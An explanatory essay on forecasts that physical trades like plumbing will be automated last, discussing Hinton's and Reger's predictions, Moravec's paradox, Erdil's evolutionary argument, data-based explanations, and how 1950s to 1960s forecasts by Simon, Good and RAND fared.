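# The track record of forecasts that physical trades will be automated last

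## What the forecast says and how it can be scored

Many economists and AI researchers expect machines to replace desk workers before they replace plumbers, electricians, carpenters and repairers. The latter work in the physical trades, where the core tasks are skilled handwork in places that vary from job to job. The forecast matters to anyone choosing a career or estimating how fast AI could change an economy in which much of the work is physical.

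The best-known current version of the forecast is career advice from Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks. In June 2025 Steven Bartlett, host of the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, asked Hinton what to tell people about their careers in a world of superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than people at almost everything. Hinton replied that machines would need a long time to match people at physical manipulation, and so "a good bet would be to be a plumber", according to The Singju Post's transcript. He also said that paralegals would not keep their jobs for very long. Hinton had given similar advice at the Collision technology conference in 2023, recommending carpentry and plumbing because machines struggle to replicate manual dexterity, according to Web Summit's *Godfather of AI on surviving the AI revolution*.

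David Reger, founder and chief executive of the German humanoid robot maker Neura Robotics, forecast nearly the opposite in August 2026, saying that robots would take every physical task within two to five years. "There will be no exceptions," he said, as quoted in Tom's Guide's *Physical AI and robotics will take every physical task*. A four-year plumbing apprenticeship begun that month would end in 2030, within that period. Reger sells robots, which is a reason to be wary of his timeline but doesn't show that it is wrong.

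### Order, capability and adoption

Each of these remarks combines several predictions. "Paralegals before plumbers" is an order forecast, which ranks kinds of work by when machines will take them over. It can be right regardless of the years in which that happens. A date forecast predicts when a kind of work will be automated, which can mean either of two dates. The capability date is when some machine can do a task as well as a typical worker, and the adoption date is when machines do a large share of that task in the economy.

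Hinton's two statements are about different events. In 2023 he said certain jobs would "survive", which concerns adoption, and in 2025 he said machines would be slow to become as good as people, which concerns capability. Reger's "take" could mean either, but Neura's own numbers make his forecast more plausible if it is about capability. Reger puts the shortage of workers in China, the European Union and Japan at 101 million by 2030, and Neura aims to deliver five million robots by the same year, according to IIoT World's *Neura Robotics CEO*. Those robots would fill about 5% of the gap if each did one person's job, or about 15% if each worked three shifts. Other manufacturers will add their own machines, but this is a long way from robots doing all physical work by 2031.

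A forecast can be right about the order of automation and wrong about the dates, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose fitters measure windows and hang blinds in people's homes, while clerks in an office price the orders. In 2026 a forecaster predicts that software will replace the clerks before robots replace the fitters, that a robot will first hang a blind as well as a typical fitter in 2040, and that robots will hang most blinds by 2045. Software takes over the quotes in 2029, and a robot matches the typical fitter in 2032. But the robot costs more per window than a fitter, customers dislike having it in the house, and in 2060 robots still hang only one blind in ten. The forecaster got the order right but put the capability date eight years too late and the adoption date at least fifteen years too early.

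Someone might check the forecast in 2045 by counting fitters' vans and find them still on the road. A rival who said in 2026 that no robot would ever hang a blind would then look like the better forecaster, even if robots had been hanging blinds since 2032.

Adoption of AI already lags behind its capability. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that language models could in theory help with or do 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, while observed use of its own model, Claude, covered 33%. The lower figure leaves out other companies' models, so it understates total AI use. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers attributed the lag to legal constraints, the models' limits, missing software and the need for people to check the output. The gap looks much wider for robots. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) found that robots can perform three-quarters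 of physical tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, but can compete with human workers on cost for only 0.3% of job tasks.

Economists have been misled before by the gap between what could happen to jobs and what does. A well-known 2009 study classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable to offshoring, meaning that they could move abroad, not that employers would move them. A decade later, the employment data showed no such exodus, according to IBTimes UK.

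A forecast of the order in which jobs will be automated needs to specify whether it means when machines can do the work, when employers adopt them, or when employment falls. AI might match paralegals long before robots match plumbers, and law firms might still be slow to use it. *‘Godfather of AI’ thinks tech won’t hurt plumbers* (Fontes) sets Hinton's prediction against a remark by a senior partner at the law firm Simmons & Simmons that clients "don't completely trust" AI. Employment figures wouldn't settle the order either, because an occupation could hand most of its present tasks to machines and employ as many people as before. Hinton expects health care to keep its workers because demand would grow. *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says this sector will be safe* (Burleigh, 2025) quotes him saying that if doctors became five times as efficient, people would simply consume five times as much health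 care.

### Which handwork the forecast covers

Taken literally, the claim that "physical work goes last" has been false for about two centuries. Power looms were weaving cloth while clerks still copied letters by hand. Reapers, tractors and combine harvesters had taken over most farm labour in rich countries before most offices had a computer. Anthropic's summary of the history of research on technology and jobs gives examples ranging from the Spinning Jenny, an eighteenth-century spinning machine, to the robots that build cars, both of which do manual work. Hinton concedes in the plumber interview itself that nobody can make a living digging ditches now, because a machine digs them much better.

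So the forecast has to be about a narrower class of physical work, and the most useful way to divide that work is by setting. In a factory, the owner can build the setting around the machine. Engineers fix every part in a known position, keep people out of the way and have the robot repeat one motion all day. Until recently they had little choice. On a panel that McKinsey wrote up in 2026, Carolina Parada, head of robotics at Google DeepMind, said that five years earlier "you had to essentially code every single step". According to EY's profile *David Reger*, businesses had to reshape their buildings and operations to suit the robots, at great cost. Farmers can also adapt the setting to some extent, for example by planting in straight rows that suit the harvester.

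Hinton's advice is about handwork in places that can't be rebuilt to suit the job. A plumber may have to work on a corroded valve that was fitted behind a boiler forty years ago, with no drawing to show where the pipe goes next. A robot's success on an assembly line is weak evidence about whether robots can do this kind of work.

The setting is apparently only part of what makes some physical jobs hard to automate. Anthropic's study of robots rates driving and warehouse jobs as highly exposed, meaning that present robots can do much of the work. It rates general repair and nursing as not exposed, because robots can do little of that work even in highly controlled environments.

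Neura's own robots were far from what Reger forecasts when the company showed them at the IFA electronics fair in 2025. According to BGR's *IFA 2025*, their hardware was good enough for many human tasks, but their AI was limited, and their first jobs were to be repetitive ones in robots-only areas of factories. They could not yet assemble unfamiliar objects as people can, which Neura described as a longer-term target. For "every physical task" to come true by August 2031, robots must learn to do this and also to work in unfamiliar homes, for example under a sink. Some developers are collecting the right sort of data. Tom's Hardware's *AI lab offers free plumbing and HVAC repairs across three cities* reports that one lab has offered free plumbing and electrical repairs in return for recording the work with wearable sensors.

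Forecasts about factories cannot settle the argument about trades, because they could come true without putting any plumbers out of business. Daniel Kuepper of the consultancy BCG told the World Economic Forum that roughly 70% of global manufacturing operations would be largely autonomous by 2050. Fortune (2025) reported a prediction by the chief executive of the chip designer Arm about factory work over the next decade.

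| Forecaster | Work | Event | When a verdict is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2023 and 2025 | Plumbing and similar trades | Adoption in 2023, capability in 2025 | No date: "a long time" |
| Reger, 2026 | Every physical task | Unclear | August 2031 at the latest |
| Arm's chief executive, 2025 | Factory work | Adoption | About 2035 |
| Kuepper | 70% of manufacturing operations | Adoption | 2050 |

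### Why scoring is hard

Every forecast in the table is open, meaning the event has not happened and any deadline has not passed. Plumbers still have work eighteen months after Hinton's interview, but this barely favours his forecast over Reger's, which also allows for plumbers having work in December 2026. Suppose a follower of Hinton had put the chance of this at 99% and a follower of Reger at 97%. Seeing it happen multiplies the odds in Hinton's favour by only 0.99/0.97, or about 1.02. (The percentages are made up, but any plausible pair gives a similar answer.) *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) cites US projections of growing demand for electricians and cooks through 2035, but these don't help to score the forecasts because they are forecasts too and have not been scored yet.

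The forecast also lacks a deadline. A defender of "a long time" or "for decades" can always ask for a few more years, so it is unclear whether Hinton would have been right if a good robot plumber went on sale in 2040. Elsewhere in the same interview, Hinton guesses that superintelligence will arrive in 10 to 20 years, while allowing that it might take 50, and says that once it does "nothing remains" that people do better. The interview leaves unclear whether that includes handwork. If it does, then by Hinton's central guess the plumber's advantage runs out by about 2045, when someone who took the advice at twenty would be forty. If Hinton meant only thinking, the plumber's advantage has no time limit.

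A forecast that could be scored would name the task, the standard, the setting, the year and a probability. An example is an 80% chance that, at the end of 2035, no robot on sale can replace a leaking valve in an unfamiliar house as reliably as a licensed plumber. One common measure is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the statement proves true and 0 if it proves false. Lower scores are better. This forecaster would get 0.04 if right and 0.64 if wrong, and a habit of overconfidence would show up over many such forecasts. Few people who talk about plumbers in interviews make forecasts this specific. Vague forecasts can still be scored on the order in which they expect jobs to be automated, which is one reason to score order separately from dates.

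Old forecasts raise a different problem, because the ones still quoted are a poor sample of what forecasters believed. People quote a prediction from decades ago because it seems to have come true, and forget the dozens of dull ones that were wrong. They also remember spectacular failures, such as Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists, which Hinton now admits was wrong, according to *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026). It is safer to score sets of forecasts collected before the outcome was known, such as surveys.

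Retelling also changes the forecasts. Storyboard18 reports that Hinton told Bartlett machines are good at thinking, "not at fixing pipes", but that line does not appear in the exchange about careers in the transcript at Metacast's *Godfather of AI*. The same transcript shows that the episode opens with a clip in which the advice is just "Train to be a plumber". The clip omits the words "good bet" and Hinton's warning, which Fontes reports, that anyone claiming to know just what will happen "is talking nonsense".

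By late 2026 the advice to learn a trade was widespread. Wangers (2026), in *We Can’t Weld Our Way Out of This*, treats it as the stock answer that displaced office workers will hear. Alter (2026), in *In the age of AI, should we tell our kids to become bricklayers?*, describes friends at a monthly get-together recommending plumbing and electrical work to the young. Counting these as separate pieces of evidence would be a mistake. If *n* forecasts are equally noisy and any two of their errors have correlation *r*, their average is only as informative as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent forecasts. Twenty forecasts with an error correlation of 0.5 are therefore equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones.

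Published rankings of occupations have a less obvious form of this problem. In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics began sorting occupations into four categories of AI exposure, a rough measure of how closely an occupation's tasks match what AI can do. Nordqvist explains that the Bureau did this by comparing five outside measures, so anyone who cites its category alongside one of those five is partly counting the same evidence twice. Anthropic's measure of observed use also incorporates task scores that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023. A measure that draws on conversations with chatbots will rank plumbers near the bottom whether robots that can do plumbing are three years away or fifty.

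Forecasters may share a premise even if they have never read one another. Hinton's stated reason, that dexterity is hard for machines, is a short version of Moravec's paradox, the claim that tasks people find hard, such as formal reasoning, are easy for machines, while tasks people find easy, such as seeing and moving, are hard for them. If forecasters agree because they all accept that claim, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the argument for it.

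## Moravec's paradox and the argument from evolution

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, stated the paradox in its usual form in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that computers could fairly easily reach an adult's level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that matching a one-year-old at "perception and mobility" was hard and perhaps impossible for them. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, quotes and criticizes the passage in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026).

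Moravec had seen the pattern in the laboratory. In *Robots That Rove* (1984), he recalled that the first AI programs played games and proved theorems nearly as well as people, almost on the first try. Around 1965, researchers began connecting computers to cameras and mechanical arms. They made the task as simple as they could, using bright cubes on a dark table. Computers more powerful than those that had handled chess and calculus could "sometimes, with luck" find and grab a block. A later robot, the Stanford Cart, took about five hours to cross a large room because its computer spent about 15 minutes processing camera images before each one-metre step.

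Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, had the same experience. In the late 1960s he and Seymour Papert were building a robot that could stack children's blocks, and even the rule "don't take a block out of the tower you are building" proved complicated. Logic had been much easier, and in *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982) Minsky described a 1956 program that found proofs in mathematical logic that were quite hard for college students. Rodney Brooks, another MIT roboticist, complained that early AI researchers had taken intelligence to mean whatever highly educated scientists found challenging. In the 1980s he set out to build robots that sensed and acted without reasoning.

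Minsky and Moravec explained the pattern differently, and the difference matters for forecasts. "In general, we're least aware of what our minds do best," Minsky wrote in *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of *The Society of Mind* (1986). Programmers would therefore struggle to write rules for skills they use without noticing, but a machine that learns from examples doesn't need those rules written down. If Minsky's explanation were complete, the paradox should have faded as machine learning replaced hand-written programs. Moravec's explanation was evolution, and if he was right, machines would have trouble with the same skills however engineers built them.

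### From old skills to late automation

The evolutionary argument has four steps:

1. Natural selection keeps improving the brain's machinery for a useful skill, so old skills run on better machinery than new ones.
2. The better the machinery, the harder it is for engineers to match.
3. Perceiving and moving are old skills and abstract thought is a new one. Moravec credited the senses and muscles with a billion years of experience, and guessed that abstract thought was less than 100,000 years old.
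4. So engineers will match people at abstract thought before they match them at perceiving and moving.

A forecast about plumbers also assumes that plumbing depends mostly on the old skills, while office work depends mostly on the new ones.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that what evolution has refined is hard to engineer. Muscles have been evolving for hundreds of millions of years, yet a crane lifts more than any animal. Engineers don't have to copy what evolution built if they can find another way to do the job, as they did long ago for brute force. The argument therefore has to be about control, the ability to see what is there and adjust the hand to it.

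In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec estimated that average computers were already a million times more powerful than people at arithmetic. The longest calculation of pi by hand ran to 707 digits, of which only the first 527 were correct, while a computer in 1989 passed a billion. People still had the advantage in perception. Extrapolating from the human retina, Moravec estimated that emulating a whole brain would take ten trillion operations per second, or about ten thousand Cray supercomputers. On this account, a skill was hard to automate mainly because it needed a much more powerful computer.

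Computers have since become that powerful. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) estimates that the brain performs 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second, which is higher than Moravec's estimate, and finds that a single H100, a chip common in AI data centres, has similar raw power. Robots still can't do a plumber's job, and a lack of computing power is no longer a good explanation.

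Moravec thought narrow reasoning was easy for machines, but he expected general intelligence to come by way of robots, which is not the view people now cite him for. In 1984 he called mobile robots the most likely route to common-sense reasoning. In an exchange published as Hanson and Moravec (1998), he accused the founders of AI of "a giant mistake" in thinking they could reach full intelligence "by just skimming off the conscious surface of human thought". He proposed building robots up in stages that paralleled the evolution of the brain. If he had been right, a machine able to replace a paralegal would have arrived after machines that could find their way around a house, or at about the same time. Instead, language models have picked up a great deal of common sense from text, without bodies. The forecast that paralegals will be automated before plumbers uses Moravec's premise about evolutionarily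 old skills without his conclusion about how general intelligence would arrive.

### Erdil's rebuilt argument

Ege Erdil wrote his version of the argument while he was a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. It fixes a serious problem in the original. Moravec wrote that the brain has a billion years of experience "encoded" in it, but evolution passes things on through the genome, which is far too small to hold that experience.

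Erdil compares the amount of information in the brain with the amount in the genome. The brain has around 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells, and storing the strength of each one in a single byte would take 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which Erdil puts at 400 megabytes, and people share a good part of that with plants, which have no nerves. (At two bits per base pair the figure would be 750 megabytes, but this hardly affects the argument.) On Erdil's figures, the brain holds about 250,000 times as much information as the genome. The genome is therefore too small to specify the connections, so evolution can only have set the brain's general layout, its learning rules and some basic instincts, and each person has to learn the rest within a lifetime.

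Erdil then asks how the brain beats machines at anything. He attributes differences in performance to computing power, data and algorithms. A person lives roughly a billion seconds by age 30, so the brain's "training" uses about 10<sup>23</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The leading AI systems of 2024 used at least that much computation and far more data. Erdil argues that they would have been superhuman if their algorithms had been as good as the brain's. They weren't, so the brain must have better algorithms for at least some skills.

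Erdil expects evolution to have produced the better algorithms where it had plenty of time and selection pressure was strong. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Basic communication is old too, but being good at it brought little advantage while everyone else was bad at it, and computers now exchange information far faster than people can. General reasoning mattered, but it is too recent. Natural selection is slow even when the advantage is large. In laboratory bacteria, resistance to an antibiotic can take hundreds of generations to become common. Erdil admits that the argument fails if evolution reaches the best possible design quickly, because more time would then add nothing.

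Erdil's comparison with AI systems shows that the brain has some advantage in learning, but it gives no reason to think that the advantage is confined to evolutionarily old skills. Law students learn to follow a contract after reading far less text than a language model does. That looks like a general ability to learn from little data, which would protect lawyers as well as plumbers from automation. To argue that the advantage lies in perception and movement, Erdil has to rely on natural selection and on the observation that robots lag, but that lag is what he set out to explain.

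Erdil suggests that one way to check how long evolution has worked on a skill is to see how much people differ at it. Selection tends to remove variation in traits that matter for survival. Nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as their neighbour's, but one mathematician can easily be ten times as productive as another. People judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers outperform everyone else, so a skill that everyone has looks easy. Erdil concludes that the wider the gap between the best and the typical person after equal training, the sooner machines should take over the task.

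In the comments on Erdil's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Stuart Buck disputed this, arguing that walking seems easy only because nobody remembers learning it, and that hardly anyone could match an Olympic gymnast however much they trained. Another reader answered that covering distance on foot, unlike gymnastics, is an ancient skill. The best runners finish a marathon in about two hours and an ordinary 30-year-old could walk it in about nine, so the ordinary person needs 4.5 times as long. An ordinary chess player given 4.5 times as long as a champion would still lose. But this comparison depends on using time as the handicap, and a large enough advantage in pieces would close the gap in chess too. There is no common unit for comparing variation in running with variation in chess or plumbing, and Erdil treats variation as only one signal among many.

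The forecast he derives is an order forecast without dates. Among the tasks he expects machines to take over early, partly or fully, are:

- the abstract parts of mathematics and scientific research, including AI research
- software engineering
- writing novels, composing music and making digital art
- the parts of senior management that people can do remotely.

Erdil expects the jobs of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later. He doesn't include teachers and pharmacists in this group, even though they usually work face to face, because he doesn't think their jobs demand complex perception or movement.

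### Whether there is a paradox to explain

More basically, Narayanan points out that nobody has checked whether the pattern exists. A fair test would take a sample of all tasks, score each one's difficulty for people and for machines, and plot the scores against each other. AI researchers have instead relied on the tasks that interest them. They ignore tasks that are easy for both people and machines because programmers solve those routinely, and they mostly ignore tasks that are hard for both because there is little progress to report. An earlier forum post, *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, attributes the same bias to people remembering the cases that surprised them.

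The table shows how this could create an apparent paradox where none exists. Most of the examples are Narayanan's, and the counts are invented for a world of 100 tasks.

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright an image is, playing tic-tac-toe (40 tasks) | Playing football, folding clothes (10 tasks) |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web, multiplying ten-digit numbers (10 tasks) | Predicting stock prices, picking hit songs (40 tasks) |

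For a table like this, the correlation between the two kinds of difficulty is

φ = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)),

where *a* and *b* are the counts in the top row and *c* and *d* those in the bottom row. With all 100 tasks, φ is (1,600 − 100)/2,500, or 0.6. What is hard for people is usually hard for machines. Now drop the two cells with 40 tasks, and φ becomes −1, a perfect paradox. The selection doesn't have to be total either. If researchers notice only one in twenty of the tasks in those two cells, the counts are 2, 10, 10 and 2, and φ is still about −0.67.

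This is a strong objection to the slogan that whatever people find hard is easy for machines, but a weaker one to the forecast about trades. Moravec's original claim compared reasoning with perception and movement, and it could be true even if tasks that are harder for people are generally harder for machines too. A person choosing a career also wants to know which paid work machines will take over first. Most of the work that employers still pay people to do is in the right-hand column, because machines can't yet do it as well or as cheaply, and the correlation across the whole table doesn't show which of it will leave that column first.

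A commenter on the forum post suggested why the contrast looks so sharp. On an illustrative scale from 0 to 10, where each step means ten times more computation, people might find object recognition easy at level 8 and difficult at level 9, but symbol manipulation easy at level 0.5 and very difficult at level 1.5. A computer at level 5 would then do every symbolic task that people can do and no visual task. Because people occupy a narrow band on each scale, improving machines could go from useless to better than most people quite fast. Their earlier failures would give little warning to anyone relying on the paradox for job security.

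Researchers used to cite computer vision as a standard example of the paradox, Narayanan writes, but stopped after object recognition improved sharply around 2012. The main ideas behind the breakthrough dated from the 1980s but weren't practical until fast graphics chips arrived. So when *Mind Children* came out, much of the solution to one of its hard problems already existed, though Moravec had no way of knowing that.

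Vision is also a problem for Erdil. By his own dates, software matched people at outlining objects in photographs in the 2010s, before fluent chatbots arrived. Sight is hundreds of millions of years older than language, so the evolutionary argument implies that language should have been automated first. A defender can reply that outlining objects is a small part of seeing, and that people still understood whole scenes better than software did. That is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test, because someone could likewise subdivide any old skill that is automated early.

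Movement skills have not been uniformly hard for robots either. Fortune's *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (2025) reported that humanoid robots could do backflips while many of them still struggled to climb stairs or pick up a glass of water. Erdil could reply that climbing is a much older skill than the backflip in evolutionary terms. A simpler explanation is that a backflip involves little besides the robot's body and a flat floor, while glasses vary in shape and location. Plumbing is much more like picking up a glass than doing a backflip, because it also involves varied objects in varied places.

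### What the mathematics of 2026 settles

Narayanan also denies that reasoning is easy for machines. He argues that the old successes came in closed domains such as chess, where the rules are complete, and that reasoning that could replace experts in open-ended fields such as law or scientific research was "still very much unsolved". In January 2026 he called superhuman AI reasoning a myth, a claim that events the following autumn severely tested.

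On 8 September OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had found a singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. This resolved one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. In October the company released 372 mathematics papers at once. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) expected them to contain clever new ideas that mathematicians could use once they understood them. In November Anthropic's models proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, an extension of Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture. Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Days later Anthropic and OpenAI each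 proved that VP ≠ VNP, a statement about which formulas short sequences of additions and multiplications can compute. Aaronson (2026) notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers had seen it as a warm-up for the P versus NP problem since the late 1970s.

These proofs make it untenable to call superhuman AI reasoning a myth. Mathematics is research, and several of these problems had defeated the best people in the field for decades or longer. Narayanan had also speculated that abstract reasoning might not be a separate skill that machines could learn without the foundations that animal brains provide. The systems that produced these proofs had no physical experience. They may have acquired some of those foundations from text written by people who did, but evidently a machine doesn't need a body to acquire them.

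The results don't refute Narayanan's claim about law. He had suggested that machines reason badly where nothing can check their work. A program can play millions of games of chess and learn who won each one, but it can't write millions of legal arguments and find out at once which were good. Mathematics is like chess because a proof checker can test a proof quickly and reliably. Scientific American connects the AI companies' fixation on mathematics with the field's focus on objectivity. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains about a "neverending shell game" in which sceptics raise the bar after every success. Narayanan didn't do that here, since he published the point about checking months before the proofs. But if quick feedback is what matters, some physical tasks could be easier to automate than some desk jobs, since a robot can find out at once, for example, whether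 a pipe leaks.

The same results are a success for Erdil, who in December 2024 put research mathematics among the tasks that would be automated early. Less than two years later, AI was settling some of the field's most famous problems. The evolutionary argument deserves only part of the credit, because AI was already improving quickly at competition mathematics when he wrote, and anyone extrapolating the trend would have made the same forecast. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* defends reasoning from first principles, as Erdil did, against that sort of extrapolation. Erdil's forecast about software also looks good, at least for capability, since writing millions of lines of checkable proof is a kind of programming. His forecasts about art and management are hard to score because "partially automated" has no threshold.

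His predictions about which jobs would be automated late have also held so far. Anthropic's study of robots found that present machines can do little of the work in general repair, which is consistent with his forecast for mechanics and plumbers. But this is only weak evidence of his foresight so far, because the forecast could have failed by now only if robots had taken over plumbing before AI took over mathematics, which few people expected.

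The gap may be narrower than the paradox led people to expect. In 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson proposed a "Robot Olympics" of everyday chores, such as using a key and making a peanut butter sandwich, that he thought would require more than robots could already do. Robots did almost all of them within three months. Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras, simple grippers and no sense of touch.

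### Evolution or data

Physical Intelligence, one of the teams that attempted Holson's chores, has a rival explanation. Its *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) attributes the paradox to "data sparsity". Machines learned to write because the web is full of text. Nobody posts detailed instructions for moving an arm to scrub a greasy pan, because everyone can already do it and nobody knows how to put it into words. This revives Minsky's explanation in a form that suits machine learning, since the data that machines learn from leaves out what people do without noticing.

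The company, which develops AI for robots, supported this by comparing two models. The first was a robot foundation model, a large neural network already trained on many kinds of robot task. The company adapted it to each chore, in most cases with under nine hours of new data. The robots succeeded 52% of the time on average and completed 72% of the steps. The company then adapted a standard model that had learned from images and text but had no broad training on robots. It never succeeded and completed only 9% of the steps. Neither model had an evolutionary history, so the earlier robot data made the difference.

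This doesn't refute the evolutionary argument, because the two explanations mostly predict the same things. Language is much more recent than handwork and much better recorded, so both predict that it will be automated first. Erdil includes both factors, and expects early automation of tasks that evolution has done little to prepare people for and that AI can learn from far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. Evolution might also explain why a child needs so few examples to learn to hold a spoon, and a robot's difficulty might be that it needs many more examples than have been recorded.

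Skills that are old but well recorded, or new but poorly recorded, can help separate the two explanations. Vision is old and well recorded, since the web holds billions of pictures, many with captions. Machines learned to recognise objects before they could hold a conversation, which favours the data explanation. Running a large organisation is a new skill that leaves few usable records. By age alone it should be among the first to be automated, but Erdil makes an exception for it because he expects severe data shortages, as well as social and legal reasons to keep people in charge. He therefore gives data considerable weight when his two factors conflict.

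The length of the delay depends on which explanation is closer to the truth. If human dexterity comes from learning algorithms that evolution refined over hundreds of millions of years, engineers may need a discovery whose timing nobody can predict. If robots mainly lack training examples, companies can buy them, and plumbers will keep their advantage for about as long as it takes to collect enough. The AI lab that offers free plumbing repairs in return for recordings of the work is betting that the second explanation is right.

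## What AI and robotics researchers predicted from the 1950s to the 2010s

Hinton's advice about plumbing is too recent to judge, but researchers have predicted capable robots since the 1950s, and most of their deadlines have passed. The original forecasts are often stranger than the lines people quote from them. Some well-known forecasters expected menial work to disappear first, but Herbert Simon, who made one of the boldest predictions in the field, expected people to keep doing rough manual work.

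### What Simon predicted

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, said in a 1957 talk that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion and would write music that critics admired (Muehlhauser 2016). A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline.

Simon's most quoted forecast is that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960 and quotes the surrounding sentences, which make it much less sweeping. Simon immediately added that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in "flexible manipulation of those parts of the environment that are relatively rough". His examples included some manual work and the operation of earth-moving equipment. He also expected people to keep some open-ended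 problem solving and face-to-face services.

Comparative advantage means that the division of work depends on who is relatively better at each task. Simon explained it in "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", a 1960 essay that Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, quotes at length. Suppose computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. Firms should then employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers, even though the computer beats both. (The example was only an illustration, luckily for Simon. Office stenographers have almost vanished, while the United States still has more than a million bookkeeping clerks.)

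By the same logic, plumbers might keep their jobs even if a robot could mend pipes, because the robot would be worth more doing other work. Simon correctly expected plumbers to still be at work in 1980, but for the wrong reason. He thought machines would be able to replace them by then, and no machine could.

In the same essay, Simon wrote that it would be surprising if machines did not duplicate the brain's problem-solving within a decade, or by about 1970. "We are much further from replacing the eyes, the hands, and the legs," he wrote, yet he expected machines to be technically able to take over every human function in organizations in much less than 25 years, which meant before 1985. These dates implied a gap of less than 15 years, an early estimate of the embodiment lag, the time between AI matching people at desk-based work and robots matching them at physical work. Both dates were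 far too early, but the gap could still turn out to be about right.

Simon also saw that factories would be easier to automate than houses, because engineers can simplify a factory to suit the machine. Langlois illustrates this with the railway companies, which laid track so that an inflexible locomotive could cross the America that explorers had crossed on foot. As Langlois reads the essay, Simon expected people to move from routine maintenance and the remaining assembly work into design, management and personal service.

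Langlois thinks the essay's predictions hold up "remarkably well", which is a fair judgment of what it predicted about the mix of jobs, but its dates were less accurate. Langlois also argued that it would still make economic sense to build machines that each do a narrow range of things. Language models have since undermined that argument for desk work, because companies now use the same model to write code, draft contracts and answer customers.

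Unlike some other early forecasters, the British mathematician I. J. Good expected animal skills to be the bottleneck and reasoning to follow soon afterwards. In 1962 he guessed that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. He thought the main problem was to build something with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine as capable as a human baby would then cost many times more, and "the baby Newton" only a little more again. By 1970 he was predicting an "ultraintelligent machine" for around 1994, 16 years later than his earlier date.

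One famous forecast from the period shouldn't count, because the quotation is unreliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising, within three to eight years, a machine that could read Shakespeare and grease a car. Minsky denied saying it, and Muehlhauser found plenty of other errors in the article, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". A 1978 article reported John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI project, as saying that domestic robots were "anywhere from five to 500 years away", a range so wide that the forecast is hard to prove wrong.

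### Robot servants

The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, surveyed groups of experts for Gordon and Helmer's (1964) *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*. The study used the Delphi technique, in which experts answer a questionnaire separately, see a summary of the group's answers and some of the reasons for dissent, and then answer again. Answering separately keeps a forceful speaker from swaying the rest. Eighty-two people took part in six panels, and just over half were RAND staff or consultants. For each event, Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each expert gave it an even chance of having happened, and reported the median.

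The automation panel expected office and service automation to displace a quarter of the workforce at some point between 1974 and 1979. It expected robots to be widely used to collect refuse, do housework and inspect sewers between 1979 and 1990. It also expected a machine that could score above 150 on a standard IQ test to arrive in about 1990.

All three forecasts were too early. US office employment grew during the 1970s, and AI reached the IQ standard only in the 2020s. The robot forecast is harder to score because it covers three jobs. Cities send remote-controlled cameras down sewers, and many refuse lorries lift bins with a mechanical arm, though a person still drives the lorry. The forecast clearly failed on housework, since few homes have any robot other than a vacuum cleaner or a lawnmower.

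The experts seem to have been overconfident too, although their ranges look wide. When the study's median date for an event was *x* years away, the middle half of the answers typically ran from about 2*x*/3 to 5*x*/3 years away, and experts were typically 90% confident that the event would happen within 1.8*x* years. The median date for robot servants was at most 26 years away. If the answers about robots followed the usual pattern, the middle half ended by about 2007, and the experts were 90% confident of seeing robot servants by about 2011.

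Gordon and Helmer were inconsistent about housework. Their sketch of the world in 2000 includes "many menial robot services", but household robots appear only in their sketch of 2100. A defender could say that the forecast of household robots still has 74 years to come true.

These experts expected jobs to be automated in nearly the opposite order from the one implied by today's advice to learn a trade. Gordon and Helmer thought robots would take over many services, "especially the more menial ones", and that the automated economy would probably need only the ablest people to manage it. The panel's list of remedies included a law to protect household and service jobs from automation, which it rated ineffective and undesirable, but no such law for managers.

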